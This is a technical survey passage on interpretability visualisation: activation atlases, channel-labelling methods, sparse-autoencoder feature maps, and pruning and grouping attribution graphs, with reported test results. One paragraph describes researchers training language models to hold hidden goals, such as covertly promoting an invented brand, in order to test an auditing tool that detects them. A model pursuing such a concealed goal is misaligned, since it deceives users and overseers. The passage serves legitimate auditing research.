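The second step limits how high the ratio can be, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it seems. If the marked area covers 0.5% of the pixels and grass covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel shows grass. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach 0.04. The method is therefore biased against large regions such as sky, although the exact limit varies because the calculation leaves out images without labels of the relevant kind.

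Bau and colleagues took channels that people had already found interpretable and asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each channel most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the Broden dataset has few words for the simple patterns that early channels detect. The method can't label a channel with a concept that is missing from the dataset, however clearly the channel responds to it.

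Random directions did much worse in AlexNet than in BERT. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. The two results are compatible because the networks and the tests differ. AlexNet applies ReLU to its channels, while BERT's output has no such function to make single columns meaningful. A direction in AlexNet also had to match a predefined concept across a whole dataset, while the BERT annotators could accept any similarity between ten sentences.

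### How to make an activation atlas

Network Dissection describes one channel at a time and does not show which channels are active together. An activation atlas shows common combinations of channels as a map of synthetic images. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made such maps for GoogLeNet:

1. Run a million random ImageNet images through the network and keep the activation vector at one random position per image, avoiding the edges. In a middle layer, each vector has about 500 numbers.
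2. Arrange the vectors on a plane with UMAP or t-SNE, two algorithms that try to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Adjust an image step by step until the activations it produces resemble the cell's average.
5. Display the image in its cell, with the name of the class that the cell's vectors support most on average.

For the fourth step, let *v* be the average and *h* the activation vector that the image produces. Carter and colleagues maximised

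(*h*·*v*) × cos(*h*, *v*)ⁿ,

where cos(*h*, *v*) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A larger *n* makes the direction of *h* matter more and its length less.

In the atlas of a middle layer, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs on the ground, bare ground, sand and water. Other regions contain text, people and fruit. Sand and water are separate in this layer, but a later layer has a single image that combines them and supports the class "sandbar". Carter and colleagues also made versions of the atlas for single classes, in which images that contribute little to the class are transparent. For "fireboat", a middle layer has separate clusters for windows, cranes and water.

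### Noodles, air tanks and baseballs

Carter and colleagues compared two similar classes by keeping only the vectors that contribute to either class and arranging them by which class they favour. For "frying pan" and "wok", images resembling noodles appeared on the wok side, probably because more of the training photographs showed noodles in woks. For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the diver's side included a shiny round shape that also supports "steam locomotive", apparently because the network uses the same detector for air tanks and locomotives. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one detector seemed to respond to both a shark's teeth and the red stitching on a baseball.

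These observations led to predictions the researchers could test on the network. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark". Noodles pasted onto a frying pan were less effective, which fits their position closer to the middle of the comparison.

Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. Across all ten, the patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about two out of five images, or one out of two with the best corner and most effective size for each image. They also compared each patch with random noise, since any patch may hide evidence for the original class.

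This is stronger evidence than a convincing picture, because a person used the summary to predict what the network would do with new inputs. But it doesn't validate the whole atlas. Carter and colleagues note that not every comparison reveals such patches, that some of the atlas's images work better as patches than others, and that they tested only one model.

### When the average resembles nothing in the cell

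The synthetic image in a cell depends only on the average of the cell's vectors, which may differ from every one of them. In the table, the first channel detects fur and the second detects noodles. The last column is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors, which is 1 if the vectors all point the same way.

| Vectors in the cell | Average | Relative length |
|---|---|---|
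| All (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 |
| Half (4, 0), half (0, 4) | (2, 2) | 0.71 |
| 90% (4, 0), 10% (0, 4) | (3.6, 0.4) | 0.91 |
| Half (4, 0), half (−4, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the second row, the best match is an image that activates both detectors equally, perhaps furry noodles, although no vector in the cell combines the two. In the third row, the image shows almost pure fur, so a reader would not know that a tenth of the cell is noodles.

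The case in the last row cannot occur in GoogLeNet after a ReLU, but it can in the residual stream of a language model. An average of zero has no direction, so the formula gives the optimisation no target. A near-zero average is worse because it still produces an image. If the vectors are (4, 0.1) and (−4, 0.1), the average is (0, 0.1). The formula mainly rewards matching the average's direction, so the image would clearly show what the second channel detects, even though that channel's activation was only a fortieth the size of the first's.

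The relative length is 0.025 in that case, which would warn the reader. The atlas can draw a cell larger when it contains more vectors, but the cell's size doesn't show how much those vectors differ. Displaying the relative length, or a few of the original image patches, would make mixed cells easier to recognise.

### Distortion and cell size

Two dimensions are too few to preserve the distances between activation vectors. Four mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for fur, noodles, wheels and water, are all equally far apart, but at most three points on a plane can be. If the layout places the four as a square, the pairs on the diagonals are 41% further apart than the pairs along the sides, so wheels may appear closer to fur than to water even though the original vectors are equally far apart. The layout can also put unrelated vectors in the same cell, where they are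 averaged together.

UMAP and t-SNE can give different maps, and both are sensitive to their settings. Carter and colleagues warn that they don't know whether a path that looks smooth on the atlas, such as the one from one fruit to many, is also smooth in the original space. They also tried clustering the vectors without a layout. This keeps each average close to real activations, but they subjectively judged the resulting images to be worse and harder to interpret. They leave the choice between the two methods open.

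Cell size matters in the same way as bar width in a histogram. With a million vectors, a grid of 20 by 20 cells averages 2,500 vectors per cell, and a grid of 100 by 100 averages 100. Large cells can hide a small group of unusual vectors, but the finer grid gives the reader 10,000 images to look through. In some examples, Carter and colleagues linked cell size to the zoom level, so that a reader can zoom in to see whether a large cell contains different things.

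### Counting important channels and connections

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) criticised activation atlases for leaving out the connections between layers and depending on random samples. Their system, *Summit*, summarises all the training images of a class in two steps.

Summit's first step, activation aggregation, finds the channels that respond most to the class. For each image, it takes every channel's maximum over positions, then selects the strongest channels until their maxima account for 3% of the layer's total. This would select 15 channels if all 528 in a layer had equal maxima, and fewer if a few channels dominate. Summit then counts how many images of the class each channel was selected for.

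The second step, influence aggregation, finds the connections between these channels. A convolutional layer computes each of its channels as a sum of contributions from the previous layer's channels. For each image, Summit takes the maximum of each contribution over positions and records the five largest for every channel. It again counts the images, this time for each recorded connection. It combines both sets of counts into a graph of the network and uses PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to select the most important parts.

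The graph for the tench includes a channel for hands holding a fish, with links from channels for scales, people and fish. Anglers often pose with their catch, so the network seems to have learned to use the person as evidence. The counts do not prove this, because a channel can be active in most tench images without raising the tench score. The maxima also omit contributions that lower a channel's activation, and the largest contribution may occur far from the position where the next channel is most active.

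### Groups of neurons with similar responses

Several channels may detect nearly the same thing, which makes a list of single channels longer than necessary. NeuroCartography, by Park, Das and colleagues (2021), groups such channels in two stages and uses "neuron" to mean a whole channel.

The first stage compares neurons by the 200 images that activate each one most. The similarity of two neurons is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 50 images, the similarity is 50/350 ≈ 0.14. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the system uses random hashing, which puts similar lists in the same group with high probability. With Park and colleagues' settings, two neurons that share 50 images have a 99.7% chance of ending up in the same group, and two that share 8 have about a 2% chance.

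The second stage separates neurons that respond to different things in the same images, such as cars and roads. It keeps neurons together only if the areas where they are active largely overlap in at least one of up to 100 sampled images.

Park and colleagues tested the groups with 244 online workers, who gave 3,374 judgements. Each worker saw image patches for six neurons and selected those that belonged together, if any. Most sets contained five neurons from one group and a random intruder. Workers wrongly included the intruder in 11.8% of cases for NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% for groups the researchers made by hand. When all six neurons were random, the error rate was 30.6%, which again shows that people easily see patterns that are not there.

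A second measure, the AUC, also takes into account whether workers recognised the true members. It was 0.91 for the automatic groups and 0.97 for the handmade ones, and chance would give 0.5. The automatic groups are therefore nearly as coherent as those experts would choose, but the test does not show that the network uses each group as a unit. NeuroCartography also cannot split a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

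### Maps of SAE features and other successors

Recent maps often show dictionary features instead of averaged activations, partly to avoid units with several meanings. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, argue against showing all features at once, because there are too many and some are poor quality. Their tool starts from a list of concepts, such as foods and animals, and retrieves only the features whose labels are similar to those concepts. They tried it on Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features in each of its 26 layers.

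The tool shows a UMAP layout next to a graph that avoids some of its distortion. To build the graph, it covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node, and connects two nodes if their balls share a feature. In one example, two features for music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but not in the UMAP layout, while the graph kept them in the same node. Another node, at the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees. The tool finds features through their automatic labels, so it can miss a relevant feature whose label is bad.

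*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) presents atlases of more than 107,000 features from two models trained on single-cell data. The atlases group features by how often they are active together. In the larger atlas, 52% of the features could be labelled by matching the 20 genes that activated them most to entries in biological databases. In data from experiments that suppressed individual genes, the features responded specifically to the genes a regulatory protein controls for only 3 of 48 such proteins. The labels described which genes occur together much better than which genes control others.

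Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) made neurons searchable by text in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They crop the 30 or so images that activate a neuron most, convert each crop into a CLIP vector and average the vectors. Because CLIP also converts text into vectors, a user can type a concept and find the neurons closest to it. The method shares the weaknesses of top examples and averages, since a neuron that responds to both cats and cars gets a vector somewhere between the two. They therefore also measure how clear each neuron's examples are and whether they suggest several concepts.

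The atlases of two layers are not aligned, so similar features appear in unrelated places. Carter and colleagues also found it hard to learn anything from comparing the atlases of two models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) addresses this with a shared dictionary of 65,536 features, trained jointly on four language models. To add a fifth model, Wu and Che run all five on the same text and fit a linear map from the shared features to the new model's activations, so that a given feature number has the same definition for every model.

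The feature activations still come from the four original models, so the map shows only what those activations can predict about the new model. The shared features explained 47–69% of the variance in the original models' activations, but only 41% for Mistral and 27% for Qwen when each was the new model. Wu and Che train a separate SAE on the part of the new model's activations that the shared features don't explain, to look for features specific to that model. To test this, they trained Mistral and Qwen to have hidden goals, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. A feature for the hidden goal ranked first in the separate SAE in all six runs.

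## Shortening graphs of how features affect the output

An attribution graph shows how a network arrived at its answer to one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges show how they affect one another, from the input tokens to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers remove weak nodes and merge similar ones.

A common test case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers who traced it by hand in several language models found that the models first retrieve Texas and then its capital, Austin. A list of active features might contain "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", which promotes the token "Austin". But the same list would fit a model that had memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin and activated "Texas" as a by-product. The graph distinguishes the two cases by showing whether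 "say Austin" gets its input from "Texas" or from "Dallas".

### A replacement model made of transcoders

Tracing effects from feature to feature is difficult because a transformer's feed-forward blocks are non-linear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced these blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones:

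*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*W*enc(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *W*dec(ℓ′→ℓ) *a*(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream, *a*(ℓ) holds the feature activations and *ŷ*(ℓ) is the predicted output of the feed-forward block.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph by letting one feature write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. But if the original model repeats the same step in layer after layer, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

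The transcoder copies the original model imperfectly. For an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than a test on ordinary text.

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds the transcoder's errors back as fixed values and keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors that the original model computed for that prompt, so its outputs match the original model's exactly.

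With these parts fixed, the direct effects between features are linear. The graph has four types of node: active features, input tokens, errors and output logits. The edge from a feature *s* to a feature *t* is

edge = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*.

If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the "say Austin" feature, the edge between them is 2. The edges into a feature add up to its value before JumpReLU applies the threshold.

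### Pruning by influence

The pruning algorithm in the appendix of *Circuit Tracing* first removes nodes and then edges:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and divide the edges into each node by their total so that they add up to 1. This gives a table *A*.
2. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edges. The result is *B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.
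3. Use *B* to find each node's influence on the output logits, weighting each logit by its probability.
4. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the highest ones, up to 80% of the total.
5. Score each remaining edge by its share of the target node's input times the target's influence. Keep the highest-scoring edges, up to about 98% of the total.

Suppose a tiny graph for the Dallas question has these edges after the first step:

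| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| "Austin" logit | 75% "say Austin", 25% "Texas" |
| "say Austin" | 50% "Texas", 50% "say a capital" |
| "Texas" | 80% token "Dallas", 20% error |
| "say a capital" | 100% token "capital" |

"Texas" has a total influence of 0.625 on the logit: 0.25 directly and 0.375 (0.75 × 0.5) through "say Austin". The other influences are 0.75 for "say Austin", 0.5 for "Dallas", 0.375 each for "say a capital" and the token "capital", and 0.125 for the error. The top three nodes account for 68% of the total influence across all nodes. Adding a fourth would bring this to 82%, so the algorithm stops at three.

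The pruned graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin and no longer shows that half the input to "say Austin" came from the search for a capital. "Texas" appears to be the only input because the algorithm recalculates the shares before it prunes edges. Real graphs have many more nodes, so a single cut rarely matters this much.

Taking absolute values prevents opposing paths from cancelling out in the scores, but it also hides which effects determined the result. If a feature has inputs of 5, −5 and 1, the net input is 1, yet the input of 1 gets only 9% of the influence.

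Ameisen and colleagues tried several thresholds for the fourth step on a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph, giving more weight to influential nodes.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The default pruning settings typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while the graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable.

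### What makes a good supernode

Many of the remaining nodes do nearly the same thing. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, and all three features affect the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merge such features into a supernode. They want its members to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction.

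The second condition matters because opposing effects cancel. Suppose two features respond to "Dallas", and one adds 2 to the "Austin" logit while the other subtracts 2. If they are merged into a supernode, its total effect is 0 and suppressing it leaves the logit unchanged, so it looks irrelevant even though each feature affects the output.

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, so they grouped features into supernodes by hand. Annotating one graph this way can take an hour or two. Three more recent methods automate this step. One compares the features' causes and effects, another compares their labels, and the third compares their responses to test prompts.

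### Grouping by similar causes and effects

ADAG, the system with which Arora and colleagues measured how far back neurons depend on earlier text, describes each neuron by two lists of numbers. One shows how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits. For each prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity *p* between two neurons' input lists and the cosine similarity *q* between their output lists, and sets negative values to zero. The neurons' overall similarity is the average of

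2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

over the prompts in which both neurons are part of the graph.

This harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.5, their ordinary mean of 0.2 would still link them, but their harmonic mean is 0. One weakness is that the average doesn't account for how often two neurons occur together, so a pair that shares a single prompt can score as high as a pair that behaves alike across fifty.

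ADAG then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as connections in a network and cuts the network where the connections are weak. Arora and colleagues tested several versions on questions about state capitals, using neurons from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for 64 clusters. Variation in size is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if neurons resemble their own cluster more than the nearest other cluster. The last column is the share of pairs within a cluster whose contributions to the outputs all have opposite signs.

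| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined lists | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Normalising, which adjusts for each neuron's total similarity to the others, made the most difference. Without it, even the harmonic mean produced very uneven clusters and grouped opposing neurons together. The chosen version almost never pairs opposing neurons, but its silhouette score of 0.19 means the clusters are only weakly separated. All three measures reflect what the researchers wanted from a cluster, but none tests whether the model uses the cluster as a unit.

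For the Dallas question, ADAG found clusters labelled "Dallas Texas" and "capital city first token". Handmade supernodes for the same model keep Dallas and Texas separate. Merging them hides the step from the city to the state, which a reader would most want to see. The user also has to choose the number of clusters.

### Grouping by feature labels

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, simply ask a language model, GPT-5 mini, to form the groups. It first writes a label for each feature from five texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Grouping then takes three steps:

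1. The model sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups and leaves out irrelevant ones.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, rarely creating new groups.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups and removing irrelevant ones.

The instructions separate features that represent a concept, such as "Texas", from features that promote a word, such as "say Texas". A graph with about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents, and one with about 585 costs around 60 cents.

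On 100 questions like the Dallas one, about states and countries, the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two others the relevant features were present but ungrouped, and in one the pruned graph contained none. This is a good result, but the language model that forms the groups is given the prompt and the three most likely answers, so it could infer "Texas" from "Dallas" and "Austin" without relying on the features. It is instructed to take names only from the feature labels, which reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out.

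Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with handmade ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a group's description and had to pick the one member among ten feature labels. It succeeded for 67% of handmade groups, 83% of groups formed from the 100 most influential features, and 93% of groups formed from the whole graph. The nine wrong options came from ungrouped features. Grouping the whole graph leaves few related features ungrouped, so the wrong options are probably easier to reject. On a second test, which used texts instead of labels, handmade and automatic groups both scored about 82%.

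Grouping by label ignores where a feature is active and how it connects to others, and it depends on features having clear labels. On the same capital questions, the method grouped 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of neurons. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a Vermont group, but the neuron graph did not.

### Grouping by responses to test prompts

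*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) examines how features respond to a few related prompts. The idea, first published in November 2025, came from several days of annotating the Dallas graph by hand, according to a post about the project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*.

For each question, a language model writes four or five test prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on the word "is". In the test prompts it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital", so the method labels it "say (capital)" rather than as a detector of the word "is".

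Fixed rules assign each feature a role, and the first rule that fits applies:

- A feature detects a word if it always peaks on the same token and does so in at least 80% of the test prompts.
- It is a "say X" feature if it peaks on function words such as "is" and lies in layer 7 or later. The method looks up to seven tokens away for the content word X.
- It represents a relationship if its activity is spread over much of the prompt.
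- Most other features represent a concept and peak on several related words.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can trace every assignment to a rule, which is harder when a language model makes the assignments. But the rules depend on a list of English function words, so they produced incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added a French list.

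In Gemma 2 2B, the method placed 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including separate ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The graph had a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a handmade version with 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic version covers more of the computation, but its supernodes contain 57 features on average, so checking their labels takes much longer.

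Nobody has compared the three methods on the same graphs with the same test. Two of the projects used Gemma 2 2B, but with different transcoders and pruning thresholds, and Arora and colleagues used neurons in a larger model.

### Testing groups by intervention

A supernode graph is a hypothesis about what happens if someone changes the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, the usual test reverses the sign of a supernode's activations and measures the effect on later nodes and the output. If the attention weights stay fixed, a direct edge is almost certain to pass this test, because it describes the same linear effect that the intervention produces. The test is informative because it shows whether the change continues through further nodes to the output as predicted.

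Such a test partly succeeded on the addition 36 + 59 = 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Arora and colleagues set ADAG's clusters to zero on the Dallas question, which Llama normally answers with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%.

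| Cluster removed | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Not southern capitals | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

These results fit the cluster labels well. Without the "capital" cluster, the model outputs the state instead of its capital. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, it still tends to output a capital ("Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City"), but with less confidence about which state. Removing most of the other clusters had little effect.

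Patel and colleagues tested their groups for the intermediate step in a similar way. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, whether the model had originally been right or wrong.

Birardi and Paulo ran a harder test, in which the intervention must produce a specific new answer. They asked the same question about a city in each of the other 49 states, weakened the features for that city, its state and the state's capital, and strengthened features from the Dallas graph. The intervention succeeded if the model then answered "Austin". The attention weights could change freely.

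| Features strengthened | Successful swaps (of 49) | Features per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Supernodes from probe prompting | 40 | 96.5 |
| Handmade supernodes | 38 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
| Handmade supernodes with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

Randomly chosen features never succeeded either. The handmade supernodes did almost as well as the automatic ones while using far fewer features, so most features in the automatic groups may be unnecessary for this purpose.

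The labelled groups were tested with more attempts than the influential features. For each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features and counted the best result. This gave a success rate of 72.8% across all pairs of states, but the best single combination at a fixed strength reached only 43.6%. Both rates are far above the 0.7% for random features.

A successful swap also doesn't prove that the model used the intermediate step, because strengthening a "say Austin" feature can produce "Austin" without involving Texas. Swaps that changed only the state features are better evidence for that step, and they succeeded for 24.1% of pairs.

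In three of the four subject areas tested, the random features lowered the original answer's score more than the labelled groups did, without steering the model towards the intended answer. A drop in the original answer's probability after removing a group is therefore weak evidence that the group's label is right.

### Errors and attention patterns that the graph does not explain

Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt with scrambled letters that asked for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

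The replacement model can also respond differently from the original to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of identical changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers, so graphs are more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones. The influence of one feature on another within a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

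Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features active near the letter B, but left out how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Interventions with fixed attention weights also don't show why the model attended to particular tokens.

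Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which it suppresses when it recognises a name. To explain an invented answer, a researcher needs to know why those features were inactive. Comparing a prompt about a known person with one about an unknown person can reveal them, but only if the researcher already suspects that something is missing.

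### Persuasive labels without causal support

A supernode can have a clear, consistent label that doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 groups. Only 12 were labelled with a step in the arithmetic, while most were labelled with surface details such as particular digits. Yet on the 20 graphs the researchers scored, the groups got 87% on the label test, where guessing would give 10%. The test only measures whether a group's members belong together.

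Labels can also name the right topic but the wrong function. Birardi and Paulo tried to change a model's answer to a question about who founded the company that makes Windows. They strengthened features labelled as the company behind Oculus headsets, which should have made the model answer "Palmer Luckey", but it answered "Rift", the name of a headset. The features apparently represented the product rather than the company.

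In ADAG, one language model writes the labels and another predicts each cluster's effects from them. For handmade groups in the Dallas graph, the predicted effects on the output had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real ones when using the best of 20 labels for each group, compared with 0.65 for labels written by a human expert. A single short label also makes the wording seem more certain than it is. Arora and colleagues list one cluster as "not[factual city answers]" in one place, which suggests that it suppresses answers in general, and as "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another, which suggests a fact about one state.
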